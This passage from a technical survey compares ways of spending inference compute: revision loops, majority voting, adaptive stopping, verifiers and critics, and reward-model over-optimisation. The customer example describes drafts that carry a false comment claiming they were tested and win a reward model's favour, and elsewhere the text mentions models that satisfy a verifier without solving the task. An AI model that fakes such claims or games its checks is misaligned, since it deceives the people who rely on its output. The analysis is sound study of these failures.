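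Refinement is still worth testing against very large samples, because majority voting settles on the model's most likely answer as the number of samples increases, even if that answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong result almost certain. Refinement that corrects a few of these wrong answers could make the right answer the most common. Bilal and colleagues observed that extra samples soon repeat the same few approaches, which is consistent with voting accuracy levelling off. With compute equal to about five ordinary answers, as in Mirzaei's tests of Self-Refine, voting can still improve and is the stronger choice for the models tested. With compute equal to 50 to 270 answers, refinement could be stronger, but only if voting has levelled off below the accuracy that refinement reaches.

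## When to revise, when to sample again and when to stop

Revision and repeated sampling draw on the same budget, and a program can switch between them mid-request. Most of the loops described so far fix the split in advance, as TPO does with its width and depth. But whether to revise or sample again depends on what is wrong with the current draft. In the customer example, if the query already keeps customers without orders, a revision may only need to change a filter. But a query built on an ordinary `JOIN` needs a different structure, and a model revising it may keep the join and adjust the details.

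Simple arithmetic shows why this makes the choice depend on difficulty. Suppose that a share s of first drafts take a workable approach and that the model carries out half of those correctly. A fresh draft is then right with probability s/2. Suppose also that revision repairs 70% of the wrong drafts that take a workable approach but never changes the approach. If the program knows that a draft is wrong, revising it succeeds with probability

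0.7 · (s/2) / (1 − s/2).

Revision succeeds more often than a fresh draft, whose success rate is s/2, when s is above 60%. On an easy request with s = 80%, revision succeeds 47% of the time and a fresh draft 40%. On a hard request with s = 20%, revision succeeds 8% of the time and a fresh draft 10%.

### Splitting the budget by difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested different ways to split a fixed number of answers between chains of revisions and independent attempts. They used a PaLM 2 model on 500 competition mathematics problems, and a verifier chose the final answer. Prompting alone did not make the model revise well, so they first trained it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while a mixture usually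 worked best on harder ones. Choosing the split by difficulty matched or beat best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the answers, for example 64 instead of 256.

The saving leaves out two sources of computation. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 answers to each problem, eight times the larger budget, to sort the problems into five levels of difficulty, and they acknowledge that they did not count this computation. They also measured the budget in answers, although the prompt for each revision includes up to four earlier answers. If the program reuses no earlier computation, eight chains of eight answers require processing about as many tokens as 240 separate answers, which is close to the baseline's 256.

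The revision model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, because its training sequences never included a correct answer to revise. Snell and colleagues therefore selected an answer from the whole chain of revisions instead of always returning the last one.

Later methods try to avoid estimating difficulty by reacting to what happens during the run. *SETS* (2025) samples several solutions, has the model check and correct each until it judges the solution correct, and takes a majority vote. The user still has to set the number of solutions and the maximum number of rounds. The published curves use the best setting for each budget on each dataset, which a user would have to find on validation data.

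### Revising until the text stops changing

In *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (ARR), Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) give the model the question and its current solution and ask for a corrected solution, or an exact copy if nothing needs correcting. ARR needs no difficulty estimate or verdict on correctness. The model always takes the most likely token, and the prompt contains no round number or history, so the same solution always leads to the same revision. If a revision exactly reproduces its input, every further revision will too, and the solution has reached a fixed point.

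Writing out a full copy just to discover that the solution hasn't changed would be slow. Replay decoding uses the old solution as a guess at the new one. The model processes up to 32 tokens of the guess in one pass, and the program checks whether each matches the token the model would have generated. The program accepts everything up to the first difference, after which the model writes normally. Confirming an unchanged solution of 512 tokens takes 17 passes instead of 513. This saves time, but the number of arithmetic operations hardly changes because the model still processes every token.

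ARR processes four solutions at once and saves computation by stopping work on any that reaches a fixed point. It keeps that solution's answer as a vote and starts a new independent sample in its place. It repeats this until the budget runs out, then takes a majority vote.

The next table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct at the largest budget in the main tests. On MATH-500, that budget was 0.8 petaFLOPs per question, enough for about 97 ordinary answers. The methods in the two middle columns replace finished solutions as ARR does but stop revising sooner.

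| Benchmark | ARR | Stop when the answer repeats | Stop after one revision | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6 | 49.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.7 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 25.3 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.2 |

ARR roughly matched majority voting on three of the benchmarks and fell behind on the others. On MATH-500, voting had already reached 83.2% with a quarter of the budget, so refinement might have overtaken it in a comparison with this many samples, but it did not. ARR collected about 16 votes per question there instead of 97. Each revised answer was worth more as a vote, but not enough to make up for having fewer votes.

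Using the saved computation for new samples improved accuracy on MATH-500: ARR reached 84.6% over all runs, compared with 81.5% for the version that didn't add new samples. That version left more than half of its budget unused, so the result shows the value of using the rest for new samples, but not that ARR makes better use of each operation.

ARR's advantage is speed. On part of MATH-500, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 176.5 seconds for majority voting. But the voting baseline could generate only a few of its 97 samples at a time, apparently four. With enough hardware to generate all 97 at once, voting would finish sooner. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal for longer reasoning. On MATH-500, one long chain used fewer tokens than voting, but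 parallel voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

Whether to use any of the budget for revision depended on the fix and break rates. ARR beat voting by 1.3 points on average where revision fixed clearly more answers than it broke, but was 8.7 points worse where revision broke more than it fixed. Two of ARR's largest gains, 7.0 and 14.5 points with Gemma 4, came from better formatting. Only about 40% of that model's samples ended with an answer in the required box, compared with almost all of its revisions.

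### A budget of twelve calls

In one of the logged MATH-500 problems, the task is to identify the curve described by (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10. It is an ellipse, but the answer in many samples is "circle" because the left side looks like that of a circle's equation. Majority voting returned "circle" by 34 votes to 27, while ARR returned "ellipse" by 13 to 5. In one of ARR's solutions, the answer was "circle" until the third revision changed it to "ellipse". The fourth revision changed nothing.

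The following budget example is invented, but draft A follows the course of that solution. Every draft or revision costs one call, and there are twelve calls. The fixed schedule writes four drafts and revises each twice. The adaptive one revises a draft until its text stops changing, then starts the next. (ARR itself works on several at once, so its order would differ.)

| Draft | First answer | Fixed: calls | Fixed: vote | Adaptive: calls | Adaptive: vote |
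|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Circle | 3 | Circle | 5 | Ellipse |
| B | Circle | 3 | Circle | 2 | Circle |
| C | Ellipse | 3 | Ellipse | 2 | Ellipse |
| D | Ellipse | 3 | Ellipse | 2 | Ellipse |
| E | Unknown | – | – | 1 | Either |

The fixed schedule revises B, C and D a second time, although the first revision changed nothing, and stops revising A one revision too early. Its vote ends in a tie. The adaptive schedule uses those three calls on A and a new draft, E. "Ellipse" already leads by three votes to one before draft E, so E cannot change the result.

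The adaptive schedule still uses one call per draft to confirm that nothing changes. If A had settled on "circle", its extra revisions would have been wasted too. Stopping when the answer repeats would also have ended A's revisions after the first one. That rule still did better than ARR on OlympiadBench, where drafts like A were evidently too rare to justify the extra revisions.

### Using confidence to choose the next step

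CoRefine chooses between stopping, revising and starting afresh from the base model's token probabilities. Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, define the confidence at one position in the answer as

C = −(1/20) · Σ ln P(j),

where the sum covers the 20 most likely tokens. If one token takes nearly all the probability, the other 19 have very low probabilities and C is high. The program averages C over 16 successive parts of the answer and passes these numbers to a small neural network, the controller.

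The controller chooses among three actions: "halt" returns the answer, "rethink" shows the model the end of its reasoning and prompts it to look for errors, and "alternative" prompts it to try a different method. Jin and colleagues trained the controller on past answers, with "halt" as the target for correct ones. For wrong answers, the target depended on which kind of retry later succeeded or, if there was no retry, on rules about how confidence had changed. Each base model needs its own controller.

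How a model's confidence changes during an answer is a better sign of whether the answer is right than its confidence at the start. DeepSeek-8B started with nearly the same confidence in wrong answers (16.66) as in right ones (16.61), but its confidence fell to 15.51 by the end of wrong answers and rose to 17.00 by the end of right ones.

The table compares CoRefine with majority voting over 20 answers on four mathematics contests from 2024 and 2025. The last two columns give CoRefine's change in tokens and running time relative to voting.

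| Model and contest | One answer | Majority of 20 | CoRefine | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME24 | 82.0% | 90.6% | 90.0% | −80% | −12% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME25 | 77.4% | 86.7% | 86.7% | −77% | −43% |
| DeepSeek-8B, BRUMO25 | 80.0% | 91.3% | 86.7% | −78% | −19% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 58.0% | 72.6% | 81.3% | −58% | −37% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME24 | 80.7% | 86.0% | 89.3% | −95% | +38% |
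| Qwen3-32B, AIME25 | 70.7% | 82.6% | 82.7% | −87% | −43% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO25 | 78.7% | 90.7% | 86.7% | −86% | −19% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT25 | 52.0% | 61.3% | 64.7% | −62% | +36% |

CoRefine beat voting or came within about a point of it on six of the eight rows. Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and only the HMMT25 gain with DeepSeek-8B is large. Jin and colleagues also report a 190-fold saving over voting with 512 answers, but this is based on the number of answers, which averaged 2.7 for CoRefine. In tokens, the saving ranged from 62-fold to 286-fold. Voting with 512 answers was often less accurate than voting with 20, so it is a poor baseline.

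With DeepSeek-8B, CoRefine used about as many tokens as four to eight ordinary answers, but the paper doesn't compare it with a vote over that many answers, which would use equal compute. The token count for Qwen3-32B on AIME24 is hard to explain. CoRefine used about as many tokens as one ordinary answer, yet its accuracy was 8.6 points higher than a single answer's and the run took longer than voting.

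One version explores several answers as a tree. In this version, at least half of the controller's decisions favoured halting on 94 of 120 problems, and the final answer was right on 87 of those 94 (92.6%). On HMMT25, the hardest contest, the figure was 16 of 20. These results may be somewhat high, because the training answers came from 30% of the problems in the same four contests, and the 120 problems appear to include those training problems.

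### Comparing and reusing long agent runs

An agent that repairs software reads files, edits code, runs commands and reacts to errors, often over dozens of steps. Two runs can reach the same fix in different ways, or fail for reasons that are hard to find in the logs. A program can't count identical answers across runs, and full logs are too long and repetitive to compare reliably or to put in the next prompt.

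In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the model write a short summary of each run's hypotheses, decisions, progress and failures.

1. The model makes 16 independent runs and summarises each.
2. It compares the summaries in pairs, with eight votes per pair, until four remain.
3. It makes 16 new runs in fresh copies of the software, with the four summaries in the prompt.
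4. A second tournament selects one of the new runs.

Comparing summaries led to better choices than comparing full logs. The next table gives the percentage of runs that passed at each stage.

| Model and benchmark | First runs | Four selected | New runs | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus, SWE-bench Verified | 70.9 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.0 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 59.1 |
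| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 72.3 | 75.3 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 56.9 | 64.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 67.4 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 75.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.6 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 56.8 |

Much of the improvement comes from selection. On Terminal-Bench, the new runs of these models passed slightly less often than the four runs whose summaries they received. Selecting one of Sonnet's first 16 runs, without any new runs, reached 73.6% and 54.6% on the two benchmarks, about two points below the full method. Kim and colleagues emphasise the comparison with a single run, but the full method makes 32. The new runs are shorter, so Sonnet's 32 runs on SWE-bench take about as many steps as 24 first runs. Selecting among 24 independent runs would therefore be the fairer baseline.

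Giving each new run summaries of four earlier runs helped more than giving it one. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet's pass rate rose from 69.9% to 70.9% with one summary, to 75.1% with four random summaries, and to 78.1% with four selected ones. Several attempts give the model alternatives to compare, while a single attempt may only lead it back to the same approach.

Reusing earlier runs can also spread their mistakes. When all four of Opus's selected runs on a SWE-bench task had failed, only 0.1% of the new runs passed, compared with 99.2% when all four had passed. Some of this gap exists because some tasks are harder than others. But the number of tasks on which all 16 runs failed rose from 73 to 94 of 500, so on some tasks the tournament evidently discarded the few successful runs and the new runs followed the failed ones. Fresh runs without summaries would still have had a chance of success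 on those tasks.

Other studies also support keeping some runs independent. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that, at larger token budgets, more parallel sessions work better than one long one. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model with a budget of 100 agents and a verifier for every attempt. Ten separate teams of ten collaborating agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared.

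### Stopping rules that fail

If a model's self-check passes every answer, every loop stops after the first draft, as happened with the smallest model running Reflexion in Mirzaei's tests. If the model is right 60% of the time, 60% of its approvals are correct, but they don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A loop with one draft returns that draft unchanged, while *SETS* would become majority voting. If a check takes as much compute as an answer, *SETS* would have about half as many votes as the same compute could produce without checks.

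Early stopping can look like successful convergence. Bilal and colleagues tested a version of ARR with separate critique and correction, modelled on *SETS*. This version left the solution unchanged in 69% of revisions, compared with 23% for ARR. But it repaired 244 answers and broke 258, while ARR repaired 663 and broke 357.

Revising until the budget runs out can reduce accuracy. In another baseline, the model kept extending and refining its solutions in this way, with instructions to change an answer only for a specific error. As the budget quadrupled, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 79.3% to 59.0%.

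ARR's own rule detects when revision has stopped making changes, which can happen with a wrong answer as easily as a right one. On LiveBench's logic and spatial puzzles, majority voting beat ARR with all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

Confidence can also mislead. ConMA, a method that stops sampling once its confidence scores leave only one candidate answer, used about half as much computation as ARR in the same tests but was 1.2 to 9.5 points less accurate at the largest budget. Jin and colleagues found that adding "Insufficient information" as an option to multiple-choice biology questions cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy with majority voting from 38.5% to 3.4%. The models they tested were more confident when they refused than when they answered correctly, so discarding low-confidence answers made the results worse. A controller retrained to recognise unnecessary refusals raised Qwen3-32B's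 accuracy to 16.3%, still below the 20% expected from guessing.

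## Noisy, missing and mistaken feedback

A scorer may underrate a good draft by chance or return no score, and a critic may object to a correct step. Random scoring errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a missing score can leave the program unable to rank two drafts. A false critique does more harm because it directs the base model towards a particular wrong change.

### Random errors in scores

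Iterative Agent Decoding (IAD) puts the order of two drafts in the prompt but not their scores, so a scoring error matters only if it reverses the order. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of two web pages with layout scores of 0.5 and 0.3. Mild noise might change these to 0.55 and 0.24, but the first page would still rank higher.

Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two scores then has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of σ√2, and the order reverses with probability

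Φ(−0.2/(σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scorer makes new errors at every call, the program can score each page several times and compare the averages. Averaging k scores divides σ by √k.

| σ | Order reversed, one score each | Average of 4 scores | Average of 16 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 29% | 13% |

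How much noise is tolerable also depends on how far apart the drafts' scores are. At σ = 0.1, noise reverses the ranking of two drafts 36% of the time if their true scores differ by only 0.05. Such close pairs become more common as a loop improves its output, although choosing the worse of two nearly equal drafts also does less harm.

Averaging repeated scores reduces noise when a judge samples a new verdict each time, but not when an ordinary reward model does the scoring, because it always gives the same text the same score.

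To test IAD's tolerance of noise, Chakraborty and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the layout score on Sketch2Code and gave IAD and best-of-N two pages each. IAD kept its lead under mild noise, but the lead shrank as the noise increased. They put the loss at about 4 to 5 points under heavy noise or when many scores were missing. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. With two pages and accurate scores, IAD led by 3.3 points with Gemini 1.5 Flash and by 3 to 4 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A loss of 4 to 5 points would have put it behind best-of-N, yet they report that it stayed ahead.

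With two pages, there is also only one feedback step, and under IAD's published equations its prompt contains no ranking yet. Noise could then affect only the final choice between the two pages. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a prompt labels the worse of two drafts "best", or about errors that build up over many rounds.

Errors can build up when a loop keeps the highest-scoring draft, because that draft's score is likely to be too high by chance. If the loop has scored sixteen equally good drafts and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.2, the highest score will be about 0.35 too high on average. A new draft that is better by 0.2 then has only a 25% chance of replacing the current best, compared with 76% if the loop had scored just one earlier draft. Scoring the current best again before each comparison brings the chance back to 76%, provided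 the scorer's errors change from call to call.

### Missing scores

In a second test on Sketch2Code, again with two pages per method, Chakraborty and colleagues withheld the score of any page below a threshold. The program can still rank two pages if at least one clears the threshold, but if neither does, both count as zero and it has to choose at random. This happens to 64% of pairs when 80% of pages fall below the threshold, and to 90% of pairs when 95% of pages do. As the threshold rose, IAD and best-of-N both fell towards the performance of a single page, and the gap between them narrowed.

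A pass/fail threshold gives all failing drafts the same score, which removes the ranking among the drafts that need feedback most. In the customer example, the first SQL query passed one of the three tests and the second passed two. A verifier that reported only whether a query passed all three would give both a zero. A program that still labeled one "best" and the other "worst" would get them the wrong way round half the time. It would do better to leave out the labels when scores are tied or missing.

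Critiques can also go missing, and a program may then count them as approval. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model solve mathematics problems and others review the solutions. In an early run, a provider's rate limit caused 29% of one critic's reviews to come back empty, and the program counted them as acceptances. Tanveer then shortened the critics' input and repeated all the reviews, but 16% of that critic's reviews were still unreadable and counted as acceptances. Final accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because the answer stays the same whether the critic fails or accepts it.

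### Wrong answers that pass the check

Many programs sample until a verifier accepts an answer. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, extra samples cannot raise accuracy beyond a certain point, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed. Let p be the chance that a draft is right, t the verifier's acceptance rate for right answers and q its acceptance rate for wrong ones. If sampling continues until the verifier accepts, the final answer is right with probability

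p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·q).

With p = 0.3, t = 1 and q = 0.1, each draft has a 30% chance of being right and accepted by the verifier, and a 7% chance of being wrong and accepted. The search ends at the first acceptance, so the final answer is right in 30 of every 37 cases, or 81%, however many drafts the program can generate.

If the program is limited to N drafts, it may also end without an accepted answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact success rate as the ceiling above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = p·t + (1 − p)·q is the chance that the verifier accepts a single draft. The table applies this formula to drafts that are right 30% or 2% of the time, with t = 1 and q = 0.1.

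| N | Right answer returned, p = 30% | Wrong answer returned, p = 30% | Right answer returned, p = 2% | Wrong answer returned, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| 4 | 68% | 16% | 7% | 33% |
| 16 | 81% | 19% | 15% | 72% |
| 64 | 81% | 19% | 17% | 83% |

If each draft has a 2% chance of being right, a perfect verifier would find a right answer among 64 drafts in 73% of cases. A verifier that accepts one in ten wrong answers would return a right answer in 17% of cases and a wrong one in almost all the rest. False acceptances therefore do the most harm on hard requests, which also need many samples.

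Feedback can raise this ceiling by raising p. If a critique lifts the chance of a correct draft from 2% to 30% and q stays the same, the ceiling rises from 17% to 81%. But if revision leads the base model to satisfy the verifier without solving the task, q rises too, which is a form of over-optimisation.

Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the more thorough tests of HumanEval+ to measure how often it accepted wrong programs. One wrong program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong than those from stronger models. For several models, accuracy among accepted programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so they could not have matched GPT-4o with any number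 of samples.

Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result on the same benchmark. The original tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. The two findings are compatible because Iyengar's percentages are shares of the wrong programs, whereas Stroebl and colleagues counted errors among the accepted ones. If GPT-4o is right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, the formula with the measured values of q gives ceilings of 97% for GPT-4o and 88% for Vicuna-7B. GPT-4o's ceiling is higher because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests accept a larger share of them.

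Because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, a program accepted on a later attempt is less likely to be correct than one accepted early. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+ in which 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. After one rejection, the task is probably hard, so a program accepted on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. On the third attempt, this falls to 42%.

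When to stop then depends on how much harm a mistake does. In this model, if returning a wrong program does as much harm as returning a right one does good, the system should give up after two attempts, even if computation is free. In measurements on two model families, where a mistake did four times as much harm as a success did good, the best limit was never above five attempts. More attempts lowered the overall value, though not the share of tasks solved, because a wrong program was worse than none.

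Rejecting right answers is often the less serious error, since the program can draw again. But it also lowers the ceiling if the verifier accepts any wrong answers. In the example with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, halving t to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 81% to 68%. With a small budget, the program may not be able to draw again after rejecting a right answer. Iyengar analysed runs of a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model estimating whether each fix was right. With one attempt per fault, discarding fixes rated below 0.5 lowered the share of faults solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one from four attempts onwards.

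### When no draft is good enough

Best-of-N always returns something, even when every draft is bad. Ordinary reward scores can't warn of this, because they only rank responses. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on choices in which people may also reject every response. The score of a response y is then

R(x, y) = ln(P(y chosen) / P(all rejected)).

A score of zero means a person is as likely to reject everything as to choose this response. Responses with positive scores count as acceptable. The program generates responses in small batches and stops once one scores above a threshold. If none does, it can return nothing or pass the request to a person.

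In an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, the number of unacceptable responses that best-of-N let through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32, presumably because each additional draft gave the scorer another chance to overrate a bad one. A strict threshold cut these failures by 70%. Another version was 22% faster on average because it returned the first acceptable response instead of looking for the best. These results come from one narrow task, and a stricter threshold will also reject some acceptable responses.

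### Asking several judges

Judges tend to be fooled by the same answers, which limits how many errors a majority vote can remove. If nine judges each accepted a wrong answer with probability 30% and their mistakes were independent, the majority would accept it only 10% of the time. Iyengar tested voting among real judges, using published verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A program either asked one randomly chosen judge or took the majority of nine such calls.

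On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, a majority vote over nine judge calls was no better than a single call, changing the share of problems solved by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. Voting raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised it for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. It makes an answer that most judges accept more likely to pass, even if the answer is wrong, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If six of the eight accept a wrong answer, one judge picked at random accepts it 75% of the time, while the majority of nine such calls accepts it 95% of the time.

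On GPQA's science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. With nine calls, the judges accepted wrong answers a quarter less often and right answers slightly more often. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 with 64.

Extra calls lower the ceiling on accuracy exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate for wrong answers by more than the rate for right ones. On MATH-500, they multiplied the wrong-answer rate by 1.052 and the right-answer rate by 1.026, which lowered the ceiling. On GPQA, the factors were 0.75 and 1.07 respectively, which raised it.

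Judges also use computation that could go towards generating more answers. Iyengar counted each judge call as equal to one generated answer. On GPQA, always using nine calls then scored 3.8 points below the best division of the budget, and always using one scored 2.6 points below it. On MATH-500, one call was almost optimal. No fixed number of judges suits both benchmarks, so Iyengar proposes first measuring the judges' error rates on a small set of labelled tasks. Plans based on these measurements came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight.

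The measurements also have to be repeated when the base model changes. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more wrong answers from the 70B model. The reward models had given the stronger 70B model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike.

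### False critiques

False critiques are hard to study in ordinary critique-and-revision loops because the final accuracy doesn't show which objections were justified. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers. Each critic then reviewed the same solutions, seeing the problem and the end of the solution but not the correct answer. If a critic rejected a solution, Gemini read the critique and revised once. Tanveer recorded the result of every rejection.

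| Critic | Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | Right answers rejected, of 52 | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-critique caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of the right answers. The critic from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, caught fewer errors but was almost always right when it objected. Only its 12-point gain over no review was statistically significant. The difference between the two critics' final accuracies could be due to chance. The weakest critic, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, approved nearly everything. It did no harm but doubled the number of tokens used.

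Gemini's self-critique rejected 18 correct answers. The revision changed three of them, all to wrong answers, and kept the other 15. If all 18 had become wrong, final accuracy would have been 43%, well below the accuracy without a critic. Gemini therefore lost few correct answers because it usually kept them despite the critiques, not because the critiques were good.

This reluctance was selective. Gemini changed its answer after 17% of the unjustified rejections and 78% of the justified ones. It may have recognised which critiques were wrong, or it may have solved each problem again and reached the same result on the ones it found easy. Having it try again without a critique would help separate these explanations.

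Letting the base model reject advice was clearly worthwhile here because it saved fifteen right answers. Gemini also kept nine wrong answers that the critique had rightly rejected, but changing them would have helped little. Only nine of the 32 wrong answers it changed after self-critique became right. At that rate, following the advice in the other nine cases would have corrected two or three more.

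Resisting advice does more harm when critiques are better. In *Feedback Friction*, where the critic knew the correct answer, resistance was mostly harmful. Jiang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as the feedback improved from a bare statement that the answer was wrong to an explanation by a stronger model. Rejecting all advice would protect a base model from false critiques but also prevent it from benefiting from good ones.

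Models sometimes follow bad advice. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, Llama 3.2 abandoned about 27% of its correct answers after reading worked solutions by the weaker Mistral model. A complete wrong solution may be more persuasive than an objection because it supplies another answer to adopt. Whose answer is under review may also matter. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* finds that models are much more likely to revise another model's answer than their own, and that they make helpful and harmful changes about equally often. People in the same study revised less often, but a larger share of their changes were improvements.

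In the most direct test of false critiques, a video-caption training experiment by Cen and colleagues, one false point per critique removed almost all the benefit. A comparable test at inference time would give the same base model true and deliberately altered critiques of the same drafts. Tanveer's false critiques arose naturally, so the problems where they occurred may differ from the rest.

### Keeping the earlier answer

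Comparing each revision with the draft it came from and keeping the better one can protect a loop from false critiques. The comparison doesn't have to be very accurate. In the earlier break-even example, revision made 5% of 800 right answers wrong and corrected 15% of 200 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy from 80% to 79%.

Suppose a scorer chooses between the two versions whenever exactly one is right, and picks the wrong one with probability e. The program then loses only 40·e right answers and gains 30·(1 − e).

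| Scorer's error rate, e | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 83.0% |
| 24% | 10 | 23 | 81.3% |
| 39% | 16 | 18 | 80.3% |
| 50% | 20 | 15 | 79.5% |

The middle two error rates are those of the noisy scores above at σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5. Revision breaks even at e = 43%, so a scorer only somewhat better than a coin toss makes a harmful loop slightly useful. The scorer has to be more accurate when most first answers are right. At an initial accuracy of 95%, with the same break and fix rates, its error rate would have to be below 14%.

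This calculation assumes that the scorer's mistakes are independent of the critic's. If one model writes the critique and then judges the revision, the error that made it reject a correct answer may also make it approve an incorrect revision. A test suite, or a judge from another model family, is more likely to catch the mistake.

For tasks with short answers, a majority vote over several solutions, each revised separately, offers similar protection without a scorer. When Bilal and colleagues refined eight solutions to each mathematics problem, later rounds continued to turn wrong majorities into right ones and turned few right ones wrong. A false critique of one solution can change only one of the eight votes. But if most of the critiques share the same misunderstanding, the majority answer will reflect it, just as the majority of judge calls often accepted wrong answers on MATH-500.

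## Systematic errors in the scorer or critic

Random errors raise a draft's score about as often as they lower it. A systematic error favours one kind of output, such as long answers or confident wording, every time that kind appears. Scoring the draft again repeats the error, and generating more drafts makes it more likely that one has the favoured feature.

In the customer example, suppose that 30% of the base model's queries are right, 1% are wrong but include a comment claiming that someone has tested them, and the other 69% are wrong and have no such comment. The reward model scores the queries with the comment highest, then the right ones, then the rest. Given one right query and one wrong one, it scores the right one higher 98.6% of the time, so it would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. Best-of-N returns a right query if the drafts include at least one right query and none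 with the comment, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

| N | Right query returned | Query with the false comment returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 4 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% |
| 16 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

Success peaks at ten drafts. Beyond that, extra drafts mostly increase the chance of selecting a comment that the reward model scores too highly. The average reward score rises with every row of the table, so someone tracking only the score would miss the decline in success.

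### The best-of-N curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall with GPT-3 models. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Best-of-N then selected responses by proxy score, and the gold score served as the measure of their true quality.

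With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy. R is measured in standard deviations of the gold score and is zero for the base model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

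The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the divergence is 4 nats. Setting the best-of-N formula from the first section equal to 4, ln N − (N − 1)/N = 4, gives N ≈ 147.

| N | KL (nats) | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
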